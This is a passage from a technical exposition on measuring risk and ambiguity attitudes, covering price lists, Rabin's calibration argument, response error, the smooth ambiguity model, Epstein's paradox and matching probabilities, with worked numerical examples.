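The last value is 0 because a coefficient of 1 or more makes any chance of ending up with nothing intolerable. No one would take that value literally, but it shows how much can depend on the method. The methods also ranked people differently by risk aversion. Across people, the correlation between estimates from two methods ranged from 0.04 (separate choices and price lists) to 0.51 (BDM-based tasks and price lists). Changing the theory while keeping the method made much less difference.

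Zhou and Hey conclude that researchers should measure risk aversion in the setting where they intend to use the measurement. A developer goes against this recommendation by measuring raters' utility with price lists and then using it to interpret their choices between pairs of answers.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each set of questions can reveal. In Holt and Laury's original list, every row offers a choice between a safer lottery paying $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one paying $3.85 or $0.10. Only the probability p of the higher prize changes from row to row. Under expected utility, a participant prefers the safer lottery when

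(1 − p)·[u(1.60) − u(0.10)] > p·[u(3.85) − u(2.00)].

The same two utility differences appear in every row, so the list covers many probabilities but provides little information about the shape of u. Drichoutis and Lusk (2016), in *What can multiple price lists really tell us about risk preferences?*, argue that the list is better suited to measuring probability weighting. They built a second list in which the odds stay even and the prizes change. Taking the curvature of u from the new list and the weighting from the old one predicted other choices better than fitting a single model to both. At even odds, the weight cancels under the original version of prospect theory, which weights each prize separately, but not under the rank-dependent version, so the new list does not remove weighting altogether.

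### Paying for one question at random

Experimenters who ask many questions usually pay out on one chosen at random, as they do with the rows of a price list. This encourages truthful answers if a participant treats each question as though it were the only one, which economists call isolation. But if she judges the whole experiment as one lottery, this payment method guarantees truthful answers only if she follows expected utility, and people who weight probabilities nonlinearly do not.

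Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested whether presenting choices in a list affects risk taking, using 571 online workers. Some made a single choice, or two choices on separate screens, while others saw the same choices as rows in a list. When the options were a sure $3 and an 80 percent chance of $4, 23 percent of the first group chose the gamble, compared with 45 percent of those who saw the list. When both probabilities of winning were halved, so that neither option was certain, the shares were 30 and 38 percent, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

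Their explanation is that a list takes away the special appeal of certainty. Suppose a participant faces two rows, each equally likely to count. In the first, she chooses a 90 percent chance of $4 over a sure $3, which already gives her a 5 percent chance of getting no bonus. Choosing the sure $3 in the second row can no longer guarantee her a bonus, so she may as well gamble there too.

A list with a sure amount in every row may make people look less risk averse than they would be in a single decision. The reason for this effect is less clear. Freeman and colleagues tested the appeal of certainty directly by comparing single choices with and without a sure option, but the difference of 23 against 30 percent was not statistically significant.

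### Small stakes and large ones

Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, raised a different objection. If u is a function of total wealth, a person who is noticeably risk averse about small sums must be absurdly risk averse about large ones.

Someone who turns down an even bet to lose $10 or gain $11, however rich she is, must get no more utility from gaining the $11 than she would give up by losing the $10. On average, then, each of the $11 is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as each of the $10. Because u is concave, the value she places on an extra dollar must fall to at most 10/11 of its starting level as her wealth rises by $21, from $10 below its current level to $11 above it. The same argument applies to each further $21, so after 50 steps, when she is only $1,050 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1 percent of what it was at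 the start. No gain can then make up for a large enough loss, and Rabin calculates that she would refuse an even bet to lose $100 or gain any amount, however large.

The refusal need not hold at every level of wealth. In another of his examples, a person turns down a 50-50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If she has $340,000, she must also turn down a 50-50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

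The example respondent's price of 25 raises the same difficulty. If her utility were the square root of her total wealth and she had 50,000 in the bank, she would value the bet on 100 or 0 at about 49.99. A utility function of wealth would need far more curvature to produce a price of 25. If that function had constant absolute risk aversion, she would also refuse a 50-50 bet to lose 29 or win any sum, however large.

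Drichoutis and Lusk note that the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied by showing that these conclusions follow when u depends on final wealth but not when it depends on the income from each bet. The respondent's u is a function of the prize alone, so the paradox does not apply to it. However, this also means that her utility for prizes up to 100 is weak evidence of how she would treat her savings. Rabin thinks that people reject small bets mainly because they dislike losses more than they like gains, and because they consider each bet in isolation.

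### When noise looks like curvature

People also make mistakes, and even random mistakes can look like an attitude to risk. Suppose a risk-neutral person answers at random, anywhere from 0 to 100, one time in five. His average price for a 75 percent chance of 100 is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50 = 70, and a power function fitted to that average gives a relative risk aversion of 0.19. His average price for a 25 percent chance is 30, which gives −0.15, implying that he likes risk. An analyst with both averages might wrongly conclude that he overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. The median of many repeated answers would be correct here, because fewer than half of them are random.

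Chained questions spread mistakes further. If the respondent says 30 instead of 25 to the first question and answers the rest accurately, the analyst will assign utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 to the amounts 7.5, 30 and 59.9. All three utilities are too low, by between 0.02 and 0.05. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that random errors can build up into systematic bias this way, but not the kind of bias that would explain their own results. The tradeoff method has the same problem because each question uses the previous answer.

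Mistakes are common enough to matter. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people make the same choice between risky options about 75 to 85 percent of the time when asked again. If the two answers are independent, a person who repeats her choice 80 percent of the time picks the option she prefers about 89 percent of the time.

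Chen and Liu propose estimating the size of the errors together with the utility function. In their model, choices between lotteries follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with each lottery's expected utility divided by σ as its score, so a larger σ means noisier choices. If σ is 0.1 for the respondent, then half the time she will choose a sure 25 over the even bet on 100 or 0. She will choose a sure 36 over the bet about 73 percent of the time, and a sure 64 about 95 percent of the time. Her certainty equivalent is the sure amount she is equally likely to choose or reject, and σ can be estimated from how quickly the percentages change around it.

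The method assumes only that u is increasing, concave and limited in slope, without assuming a formula for it. These restrictions let Chen and Liu find the best-fitting function efficiently and prove limits on how far it is likely to be from the true one. The limits also indicate which lotteries would be most informative to ask about.

So far they have tested the method only on a simulated decision-maker who satisfies its assumptions. With real people, those assumptions could introduce new errors. Concavity rules out risk seeking, so if a risk-neutral person makes random mistakes, her estimated curve can bend to fit the ones that look risk averse but not the ones that look risk seeking. Expected utility rules out probability weighting, so the method would attribute the colleague's choices to a curved u.

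The form of the error is also an assumption. Zhou and Hey quote the economist Nathaniel Wilcox's warning that this assumption may matter more than the choice between expected utility and a rank-dependent theory. They tried a different error model on their token data and found only small changes, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.93 between the old and new estimates of risk aversion.

### Checks to run before measuring ambiguity

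An analyst should first repeat some questions, spaced well apart, to measure how much a person's answers vary. A difference between two methods means little if it is no larger than the difference between two answers to the same question. The analyst should also check that the person never prefers a bet that pays less than the alternative in every case.

The next step is to test for probability weighting. At even odds, the respondent and her colleague would answer as follows:

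| Question | Respondent | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 or 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Value of 25 or 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Value of 100 or 25 | 56.25 | 43.75 |
| Value of a bet on the previous two answers | 25 | 15.63 |
| Tradeoff sequence starting from 16 | 36, 64, 100 | 28, 40, 52 |

The fourth row is the earlier check on expected utility. The colleague fails it because his answer does not match the first row. If a person's mismatch is larger than the usual variation in her answers, the analyst should take u from the tradeoff sequence or fit a model with weights.

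Wakker and Deneffe suggest checking the tradeoff sequence with new reference amounts. The respondent finds an even bet on 36 or 1 as good as one on 16 or 9, so she should also find an even bet on 64 or 1 as good as one on 36 or 9. If she does not, she may have made a mistake in the sequence, and the analyst can show her the conflicting answers and ask which she wants to change.

Asking what chance of winning 100 is as good as a sure 25 can reveal a shift in the reference point. Freeman and colleagues also recommend testing whether a choice list changes people's choices by giving a separate group only one of its rows.

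Finally, the analyst should ask about the known and unknown urns in the same way, with the same prizes and the same payment rule. If the 25 came from a price list and the 21.76 from a buying price, the change of method could explain some or all of the difference.

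## How the smooth ambiguity model divides the two attitudes

An analyst who asks about both urns in the same way learns that the example respondent values the unknown bet at 3.24 less than the known one. That gap could come from a mild dislike of ambiguity in someone who thinks the urn might hold almost any mix, or from a strong dislike in someone who thinks the mix is close to even. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposed a model that separates these explanations. The model adds a second-order belief μ and an ambiguity index φ to the utility function u. μ represents how much weight a person gives to each candidate set of odds, and φ represents how much she minds being unsure which set is right.

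### Working through the unknown urn

The smooth ambiguity model gives an act f the value

V(f) = E_μ[ φ( E_π[u(f)] ) ].

Each model π is a candidate probability distribution over the states of the world. If the respondent knew that π was right, f would be a lottery with expected utility E_π[u(f)]. The function φ transforms the expected utility under each model, and E_μ averages the results using the weights she gives the models.

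She thinks the unknown urn gives her colour either a 25 percent or a 75 percent chance, with both equally likely. Since u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0, the bet's expected utility is 0.25 under one model and 0.75 under the other. Applying her ambiguity index, φ(y) = √y, gives 0.5 and 0.866, which average 0.683. Squaring this average undoes φ and gives a utility of 0.4665. Undoing u(x) = √(x/100) then converts that utility to money, giving 100 × 0.4665² = 21.76. A bet on the other colour swaps the two chances and leaves the average unchanged.

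The table compares this with the known urn and with a third case, in which she believes the urn holds only one colour but has no idea which.

| Step | Known urn | Chances of 0.25 or 0.75 | Chances of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility under each model | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 and 1 |
| After applying φ | 0.707 | 0.5 and 0.866 | 0 and 1 |
| Average | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.5 |
| After undoing φ | 0.5 | 0.4665 | 0.25 |
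| Certainty equivalent | 25 | 21.76 | 6.25 |

The known urn has only one model, so applying φ and undoing it cancel out, which is why φ doesn't affect how she values lotteries. In the other two columns, her average chance of winning is still one half, and her u and φ are the same. Only her beliefs differ between those two columns, and the wider disagreement between the models lowers her value from 21.76 to 6.25.

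### Three axioms and where φ comes from

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three axioms. The first is that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which allowed the analyst to measure u.

The second axiom is about bets on which model is right, called second-order acts. For example, a bet could pay the respondent 100 if red has a 75 percent chance and nothing if it has a 25 percent chance, and be settled by opening the urn and counting. Under the axiom, she ranks such bets by subjective expected utility, as in Savage's theory. Her probabilities for the models are μ, and her utility function for these bets, v, may differ from u. If her function is v(x) = (x/100)^¼, she values this bet at 6.25, although she would pay 25 for a fair coin flip with the same prizes. Her more cautious neighbour, whose utility for lotteries is (x/100)^¼, values a coin flip exactly as the respondent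 values an even bet about the urn's contents.

The third axiom connects the two kinds of bet. For each model, the analyst works out the certainty equivalent of the lottery that the act would be if that model were right. The person then values the act as she would value a second-order act paying those amounts. For the respondent, a 25 percent chance of 100 is worth 6.25 and a 75 percent chance is worth 56.25. Her bet on the unknown urn is thus as good to her as a bet that pays 6.25 under one model and 56.25 under the other:

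½ × v(6.25) + ½ × v(56.25) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.866 = 0.683 = v(21.76).

If a fair coin decided between 6.25 and 56.25, she would use u instead of v and value the gamble at 25.

In general, the certainty equivalent under model π is u⁻¹(E_π[u(f)]), where u⁻¹ converts a utility back into money. Applying v and averaging over the models gives

V(f) = E_μ[ v( u⁻¹( E_π[u(f)] ) ) ],

which is the original formula with φ = v∘u⁻¹, meaning "undo u, then apply v". For the respondent, u⁻¹(y) = 100y² and v(100y²) = √y.

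The ambiguity index therefore compares two attitudes to risk, one towards lotteries and one towards uncertainty about the odds. A working paper of the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), defines an ambiguity-averse person as one who weakly prefers a sure amount to an act whenever the amount's utility equals the average of the act's expected utilities. If u and v stay the same when her beliefs change, she is ambiguity-averse exactly when φ is concave, or equivalently when v is a concave function of u. If φ is a straight line, she averages the models into one probability distribution and chooses as someone who follows Savage's theory would.

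In the working paper's everyday example, a manager asks several experts for a venture's chance of success and gets different answers. She may put a 20 percent chance on one expert being the best informed and still trust that figure much less than a 20 percent chance in a lottery. A concave φ represents her extra caution. The specialists' dispute over a medical procedure puts a rater in the same position, unsure whether to believe 25 percent or 75 percent.

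The first axiom excludes people who weight probabilities, though Klibanoff and colleagues note that rank-dependent preferences could replace expected utility inside φ. An analyst who skips this change can get even the direction of such a person's ambiguity attitude wrong. The respondent's colleague, who has linear utility and weights of p², also values the known bet at 25. Suppose his φ is linear and he shares her beliefs about the unknown urn. His weights for the two chances are 0.0625 and 0.5625, which average 0.3125, so he values the unknown bet at 31.25. He looks ambiguity seeking, but he is ambiguity neutral, and the whole difference comes from his probability weights.

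### A coefficient that depends on the scale of utility

Analysts who need a formula for φ often want a single number for ambiguity aversion. By analogy with risk, Klibanoff and colleagues use −φ″/φ′. It is the same at every level of utility when

φ(x) = −(1/α)·e^(−αx),

where α is positive for an ambiguity-averse person (and is not the exponent of a power utility function). They call this constant ambiguity aversion. It means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome of two acts never changes which one she prefers.

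The respondent's own index does not have this property, because its coefficient, 1/(2y), falls as utility rises. Raising the unknown bet's prizes from 100 or 0 to 225 or 25 adds 0.5 to the utility of each. Ambiguity then lowers the bet's value to her by 0.016 in utility instead of 0.033. Under constant ambiguity aversion, the reduction would have stayed at 0.033.

An exponential φ with α of about 1.08 also gives 21.76 for her original bet. This value of α means little without the utility scale, which here sets u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. If another analyst sets u(100) = 100 instead, every utility is a hundred times larger, so α must be a hundred times smaller, about 0.0108, to describe the same person. If he used 1.08 with his own utilities, he would predict that she values the unknown bet at 6.57.

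In general, if an analyst replaces u with au + b, where a is positive, he must also replace φ with an index whose value at ay + b equals φ's value at y. This divides the coefficient of ambiguity aversion by a. Adding a constant to u also matters when φ is a power function. If the analyst adds 1 to all of the respondent's utilities but keeps the square root as her ambiguity index, his prediction for the unknown bet rises to 23.96, which makes her look less ambiguity averse than she is.

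Klibanoff and colleagues prove that one person is more ambiguity averse than another exactly when the first person's φ is a concave function of the second's, but their definition covers only pairs of people who share the same u and the same beliefs. It therefore does not cover people whose utility functions have different shapes, even though setting the utility of the same two prizes to 0 and 1 for everyone gives the numbers a common scale.

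### Splitting the premium into two parts

Measuring ambiguity aversion in money avoids the problem of scale. *Alpha as Ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino, 2013) extends Pratt's approximation of the risk premium to the smooth ambiguity model. The result follows from using Pratt's formula twice.

Under any one model the act is a lottery, so the person gives up about half of A_u times the variance of the prize, where A_u is her coefficient of absolute risk aversion for lotteries. The expected prize also differs from one model to another. She treats that variation as a bet about which model is right, and gives up about half of A_v times its variance, where A_v is the coefficient of v. The total variance σ² is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their expected prizes, σ_μ². Collecting terms gives

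premium ≈ ½·A_u·σ² + ½·(A_v − A_u)·σ_μ².

The first part is the premium she would pay if the odds were known and equal to her average odds. The second part is the extra premium for ambiguity, which is zero if she is equally risk averse towards both kinds of uncertainty. Rescaling u does not change either coefficient.

Suppose a bet on the unknown urn pays 60 or 40. The risk part is 0.50, the same as at known even odds. The respondent's expected prize is 45 under one model and 55 under the other, so the variance between models is 25. At 50, her A_v is 0.015 and her A_u is 0.01, so the formula adds an ambiguity premium of 0.0625, close to the exact figure of 0.063. For the bet on 100 or 0, the formula gives an ambiguity premium of 1.56, while the exact figure is 3.24. Like Pratt's original, it is poorly suited to large bets.

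An analyst who assumes even odds and attributes her whole premium on the smaller bet to risk would estimate A_u as 0.01125 instead of 0.01. This error grows as the models differ more. The formula also estimates no ambiguity premium when two models imply the same expected prize but different spreads of prizes, because σ_μ² is then zero, even though the exact premium may not be zero.

### The worst case and maxmin expected utility

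As α rises, the person's value for the act moves towards its value under the least favourable model. With chances of 0.25 and 0.75 and the respondent's u, an exponential φ gives:

| α | Value of the unknown bet |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 25 |
| 1.08 | 21.76 |
| 10 | 10.15 |
| 100 | 6.60 |
| Limit as α grows | 6.25 |

The limit corresponds to maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. A person who follows it has a set Π of candidate distributions, called priors, and values an act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

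V(f) = min over π in Π of E_π[u(f)].

Maxmin explains Ellsberg's urns without weights or φ, but its set of probabilities is hard to interpret. If a maxmin person values the unknown bet at 21.76, the lowest winning chance in her set must be 0.4665. She might believe that the urn is that close to even and judge every bet by its worst case. Or she might consider a much wider range of mixes possible and be only mildly averse to ambiguity, in which case the narrow set reflects both her beliefs and her attitude.

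Klibanoff and colleagues point out that this makes comparisons hard to interpret. If a person's set is larger in one situation than in another, she may have worse information there or be more averse to ambiguity, and an analyst cannot tell which from the set alone. The analyst can treat the set purely as belief, but only by assuming that everybody has the most extreme attitude possible.

The distinction matters when people get new information. With the respondent's numbers, a maxmin person with chances of 0.25 and 0.75 values the unknown bet at 6.25, and so does someone with φ(y) = √y who thinks the urn holds only one colour but doesn't know which. Suppose both learn that the urn holds at least 25 balls of each colour. The first person already believed that, so she has no reason to change her answer. The second has to give up both of her models, and if she adopts 0.25 and 0.75 instead, her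 value rises to 21.76.

### Epstein's two thought experiments

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argued that the smooth model does not really separate the two attitudes. His first thought experiment uses a main urn with one red ball and two others that are blue or green. The colours of those two depend on a label drawn from a second urn, the construction urn. It holds three labels, one marked r and the other two marked b or g in unknown proportions. If the label drawn is r, one ball is blue and the other green. If it is b, both are blue, and if it is g, both are green.

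People who dislike ambiguity would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "blue or green" than on "red or green". Epstein expects them to treat the labels the same way, preferring r to b and "b or g" to "r or g". But a bet on a label is a bet on which composition the main urn has, and the second axiom requires subjective expected utility for such bets. No single probability for b fits both preferences, for the same reason that none fits the usual choices between Ellsberg's urns. Epstein adds that the labels are, if anything, more ambiguous than the colours, because blue has at least a one in nine chance whatever the labels are, while there may be no b label at all.

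Epstein then varies what the person knows. The construction urn now holds 90 labels, of which 30 are r and the other 60 are either b or g. In a second scenario, she also learns that there are at least 20 b labels and at least 20 g labels. A bet on blue should be worth more to her in the second scenario, because the situation is less ambiguous. Yet she has no reason to favour b over g in either scenario, and her value for a bet on r should not change, so μ is the same in both. Her attitude to risk is also the same. Only a change in φ can explain the higher value, although φ was supposed to depend on the person and not on the urn. If Epstein is right, a developer could not measure a rater's φ with coloured balls and then use it to interpret her choices between medical answers.

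Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein chose the wrong set of models. What the person is missing is how many labels of each kind the construction urn holds, and his models describe only which label someone draws. In their version the urn has six labels, two of them r, so there are five possible compositions, from four b and no g to no b and four g. The chance of blue under these is 5/9, 4/9, 3/9, 2/9 or 1/9. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the first and the last. If the respondent gives equal weight to every composition that remains possible, she values bets on 100 or 0 as follows:

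| Bet | Without the extra information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Red ball, or label r | 11.11 | 11.11 |
| Blue ball | 9.75 | 10.69 |
| Label b | 6.34 | 10.14 |

Her u and φ stay the same throughout, and only μ changes with the information. She is averse to ambiguity about both the colours and the labels, and more strongly about the labels, as Epstein thought reasonable.

The reply answers the paradox, but an analyst who assumes the wrong models can still mismeasure φ. Suppose he sees her two prices for the blue bet, assumes Epstein's three models with equal weights, and fits a power function for φ. He would estimate an exponent of 0.87 in the first scenario and 0.96 in the second, when the true exponent is 0.5 in both. He would wrongly conclude that she is only slightly averse to ambiguity and that her attitude changes with the situation.

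Epstein anticipated the move to a richer set of models and objected that if the construction urn exists only in the person's mind, an analyst could always redescribe her bets until they fitted, making the second axiom impossible to refute. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that the axiom is testable whenever that urn is real. They add that, before seeing any results, the analyst should choose states that include all the information the person has. That rule can be hard to follow outside the laboratory, where the analyst may not know what information a person is relying on.

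They also disagree about compound lotteries. Epstein imagines telling the person that the labels have the probabilities she had assigned to them. If her u, φ and μ all stay the same, she still prefers red to blue, even though she could now multiply out the probabilities and find that both have a one in three chance. On this view, an ambiguity-averse person in the smooth model makes mistakes with compound lotteries. Klibanoff and colleagues reply that learning the contents of the construction urn leaves only one model, so the ambiguity disappears and she values both bets at 11.11. Experiments can examine how closely ambiguity aversion and mistakes with compound lotteries go together in real people.

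The second thought experiment uses bets on two urns rather than bets about models. Each urn holds 50 red and blue balls, and the urns were filled by unconnected people. Epstein first considers a coin flip that decides whether a person bets on red from the first urn or red from the second. He argues that the person gains nothing from the flip, because betting on one urn gives no protection against a bad mix in the other. He also thinks an ambiguity-averse person should prefer a known even chance to a coin flip between blue from the first urn and red from the second. Maxmin allows both preferences together, but Epstein proves that a smooth model with a concave φ does not.

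Klibanoff and colleagues accept the second preference and reject the first. In their view, the coin flip between urns spreads the exposure, much as holding two unrelated shares does. Suppose the respondent thinks each urn gives red a 25 or a 75 percent chance, independently of the other. Her overall chance with the coin flip is then 25, 50 or 75 percent, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, and she values it at 23.34 instead of 21.76. Under maxmin the worst case is still 25 percent, so the coin flip adds no value. Experimenters can therefore test the two theories against each other by offering this choice, and Klibanoff and colleagues cite early evidence that ambiguity-averse people do value the coin flip.

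### What ordinary choices can recover

Epstein also observed that preferences among ordinary acts do not always determine μ and φ. Suppose, for example, that a second person has the respondent's utility function and φ(y) = y^0.91, and believes that the unknown urn holds only one colour but doesn't know which. He is much less ambiguity averse than she is and perceives much more ambiguity. Yet both value a bet on either colour at 21.76, so these bets do not reveal the difference between them.

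Changing the prizes hardly helps to distinguish the two people. As long as the lower prize is 0, they give the same price for every bet on red or black. For a bet that pays 100 or 25, she says 55.47 and he says 55.67, a difference that ordinary variation in their answers would easily hide. A bet on which colour makes up most of the urn does distinguish them. If the prize is 100, she values that bet at 6.25, while he still says 21.76 because he treats the majority colour and the colour of the drawn ball as the same thing. To offer this bet, the experimenter must open the urn afterwards and must know that she is unsure about the urn's contents.

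Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, show that choices can reveal even the models. The main condition is that the set of models must be identifiable, which means that a full enough description of the state of the world would reveal which model was right. An urn that someone opens after the draw satisfies this condition, because the state then includes both the colour of the ball and the contents of the urn. An endless series of draws with replacement also satisfies it, because the share of red balls drawn would settle at the true proportion.

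They find the relevant events by looking for those that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. For such an event, a person's choice between two acts that differ only if the event happens does not depend on what both pay if it doesn't, and the same is true of the opposite event. The formula shows why this works. For the respondent,

V(f) = ½·φ(expected utility if mostly red) + ½·φ(expected utility if mostly black).

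Making the same change to what two acts pay when the urn is mostly black alters only the second term and cancels out of the comparison. "The urn is mostly red" therefore satisfies the principle, but "the ball is red" does not, because her payoffs on red and black are combined inside each φ. The events that satisfy the principle are, in effect, the ones that create ambiguity when she lacks information about them.

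Denti and Pomatto prove that preferences satisfying their axioms determine μ completely, and u and φ up to the usual rescalings. The exception is a person with a linear φ, whose choices reveal only her average probabilities. An analyst need not decide in advance which models the person has in mind, which is useful in the paper's example of a policy maker facing a new virus, where epidemiologists disagree about which factors matter. But the theorem assumes preferences over a very large collection of acts and applies only when μ gives no single model positive weight, so it does not cover the respondent with her two models.

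*Identification of smooth ambiguity* (Polemarchakis, Selden and Song, 2025) addresses the same problem in financial markets, giving sufficient conditions under which an investor's demand for consumption and assets identifies her smooth ambiguity preferences. Demand functions specify what she would buy across a range of prices and incomes, so they contain far more information than a few trades.

These results all assume that a person's φ and μ stay fixed as she becomes better off. Ozbek (2026) drops that assumption in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*. He cites a 2019 experiment by Baillon and Placido in which ambiguity aversion tended to fall as people became better off, and asks whether such a change comes from beliefs or attitude. A falling ambiguity premium does not prove that either has shifted, because the premium can change even when φ is fixed, as the respondent's does when the prizes rise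 to 225 or 25.

Ozbek's method groups the states into cells, one for each model, and starts with small transfers between states. Suppose the respondent has a sure 25, and an analyst offers to change it to 36 if the urn is mostly red and the ball is red, and to 4 if the urn is mostly red and the ball is black. In all other cases she keeps 25. She is indifferent, because her expected utility within that cell is still 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. She is also indifferent to the reverse transfer, which pays 16 on red and 64 on black. In both transfers, a utility change of 0.1 on red offsets an opposite change of 0.3 on black, so the analyst can infer that she thinks red is three times as likely as black when the urn is mostly red.

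When the transfer runs between cells, the offer pays 36 if the urn is mostly red and the ball is red, 4 if the urn is mostly black and the ball is red, and 25 otherwise. The average expected utility across the two models is again 0.5, but the models now disagree, and she values the offer at 24.72. She values the reverse transfer, with 16 and 64, at 24.72 too. Because no rate of exchange leaves her indifferent in both directions, the analyst can infer that the two states belong to different models. Further trade-offs between cells reveal the weight she gives to each model and the shape of φ. Repeating the questions at a higher level of utility shows whether those weights, or the chances within each cell, have changed.

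The full procedure needs at least three cells, because the analyst uses a third to balance changes in the other two. With only two possible mixes in the respondent's urn, the analyst would have to add a third. Ozbek also assumes that the cells stay the same at every level of utility and that indifference is exact, with no variation in answers from day to day.

His conclusions about beliefs are stronger than those about attitude. Under his axioms, a person's choices determine her beliefs at each level of utility. They can also show that a single φ fits her choices at every level. But if an analyst fits a different φ at each level, differences between them do not by themselves prove that her attitude has changed.

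## Eliciting ambiguity attitude after utility is known

The theorems that recover φ and μ from choices assume far more answers than one person can give, so in practice an analyst asks a few questions and fills the gaps with assumptions. The analyst can elicit the certainty equivalent of an ambiguous bet and convert it to utility with the utility function already measured. Another procedure, which needs no utility function, is to elicit a matching probability: the known chance of winning a prize that a person finds as good as winning the same prize if an uncertain event occurs. With either procedure, the analyst still has to distinguish a strong dislike of ambiguity from a belief that the odds are very uncertain.

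### From a certainty equivalent to φ

The example respondent values a bet of 100 or 0 on the unknown urn at 21.76. The analyst knows that u(x) = √(x/100), so the bet has a utility of 0.4665 for her. He assumes that she has two models in mind, with winning chances of 0.25 and 0.75, and that she gives them equal weight. The smooth model then requires

φ(0.4665) = ½φ(0.25) + ½φ(0.75).

The analyst can choose two values of φ freely, as he could with u. If he sets φ(0.25) = 0 and φ(0.75) = 1, her answer implies that φ(0.4665) = ½. Her φ reaches ½ sooner than an ambiguity-neutral person's, which would reach it at 0.5, so hers rises faster at first and then flattens. One answer gives only one point on the curve, so he needs more bets or a formula to get the rest. Among power functions, only φ(y) = √y fits.

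Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, collected certainty equivalents for both kinds of bet. In one task, participants chose between various sure amounts and a lottery paying €25 or €4 at even odds. In another, they chose between sure amounts and a bet on an urn of unknown contents. One "expert" said the bet was certain to pay €25, and another said it was certain to pay €4. If a participant thinks one of the two must be right, she is uncertain only about which one, so her answer depends on v, her utility function for bets about which model is right.

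The analyst can therefore trace v just as he traced u. One such bet pays 100 if one expert is right and 0 if the other is right. The respondent values it at 6.25, so v(6.25) = ½. If the lower prize is 6.25 instead of 0, she values the bet at 31.64, so v(31.64) = ¾. Since u(6.25) = 0.25 and u(31.64) = 0.5625, he has two points on her ambiguity index, φ(0.25) = ½ and φ(0.5625) = ¾, without assuming a formula for φ.

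The procedure depends on an accurate u. With the mistaken exponent of 0.6 from the earlier example, her 21.76 converts to a utility of 0.40. That is below the 0.43 that even a logarithmic φ would give, and a logarithmic φ is more sharply curved than the square root, so the error makes her look more ambiguity averse than she is.

### Matching probabilities and why utility cancels

To find a matching probability, the analyst has the respondent choose between two bets. One pays 100 if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and the other pays 100 with a stated chance. The analyst raises the stated chance from row to row, as in a price list, and looks for the row where the respondent switches to the second bet.

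Call the event E and the matching probability m. As before, scale utility so that u(100) = 1 and u(0) = 0. Under any model π, the bet on E has an expected utility of

π(E)·1 + (1 − π(E))·0 = π(E),

so its value in the smooth model is E_μ[φ(π(E))]. The lottery has the same chance m of winning whichever model is right, so its expected utility is always m and its value is φ(m). She is indifferent between the two, which gives

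φ(m) = E_μ[φ(π(E))].

The switching point m doesn't depend on the respondent's utility function, because the two options share the same two prizes and the scaling fixes the utility of both. For the respondent, √m = ½√0.25 + ½√0.75 = 0.683, so m = 0.4665. Someone with her φ and beliefs but a linear utility function would value the bet at 46.65 instead of 21.76, but would still switch at a known chance of 46.65 percent.

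Even with the cancellation, m can vary with the prizes. With the earlier prizes of 225 or 25, the respondent's matching probability would rise to 48.4 percent, so the analyst should keep both prizes fixed throughout. The analyst still needs u to express her ambiguity premium in money, or to predict her choices when an option has more than two possible outcomes.

Probability weighting may cancel too, depending on the theory. Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, base their method on a theorem that matching probabilities can capture ambiguity attitudes. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021), in *Belief hedges*, explain that under many models, an analyst who uses matching probabilities doesn't need to measure utility or probability weighting. These models give the event a single decision weight W(E), and the matching probability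 m is the known chance whose weight w(m) equals W(E).

This method can give the wrong result for the respondent's colleague, who has a linear φ and weights of p². If he averages the chances of 0.25 and 0.75 before applying his weights, he will switch at 50 percent. If he applies his weights under each model separately, he will switch at 55.9 percent and look ambiguity seeking, as he did when he priced the bet that way.

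### Asking about both colours

An ambiguity-neutral person who thinks red has a 46.65 percent chance would give the same answer for red as the respondent. For black, she would say 53.35 percent, while the respondent again says 46.65.

An ambiguity-neutral person's answers for an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, whatever she believes. A total below 100 indicates ambiguity aversion, and one above 100 indicates ambiguity seeking. The last person in the table has the same φ and the same two models as the respondent, but gives a weight of 0.7 to the model in which red has a 75 percent chance.

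| Person | Red | Black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 46.65 | 46.65 | 93.3 |
| Ambiguity neutral, thinks black is likelier | 46.65 | 53.35 | 100 |
| Ambiguity averse, thinks red is likelier | 57.2 | 37.2 | 94.4 |

If the analyst had asked the last person only about red, he might have concluded that she likes ambiguity.

Asking about both colours can hide a respondent's ambiguity attitude if the experimenter pays for one question chosen at random. Suppose the red and black questions are equally likely to count, and she chooses the urn in both. Her overall chance of winning is then one half whatever the urn contains, as in Raiffa's coin flip. If she notices this, she should keep choosing the urn until the known chance reaches 50 percent, and she will look ambiguity neutral. In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues think it more likely that people treat each choice in isolation,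 since this strategy usually requires knowing the experiment's design. They still advise experimenters to encourage participants to treat each choice separately, because even a few strategic participants can distort the results.

### The same answer from different beliefs

The two-colour check reveals whether a person's beliefs favour one colour. It does not show how uncertain she is about the odds. All of the following combinations, with equal weight on the two chances, give 46.65 percent for both red and black:

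| Chances the person has in mind | Ambiguity index |
|---|---|
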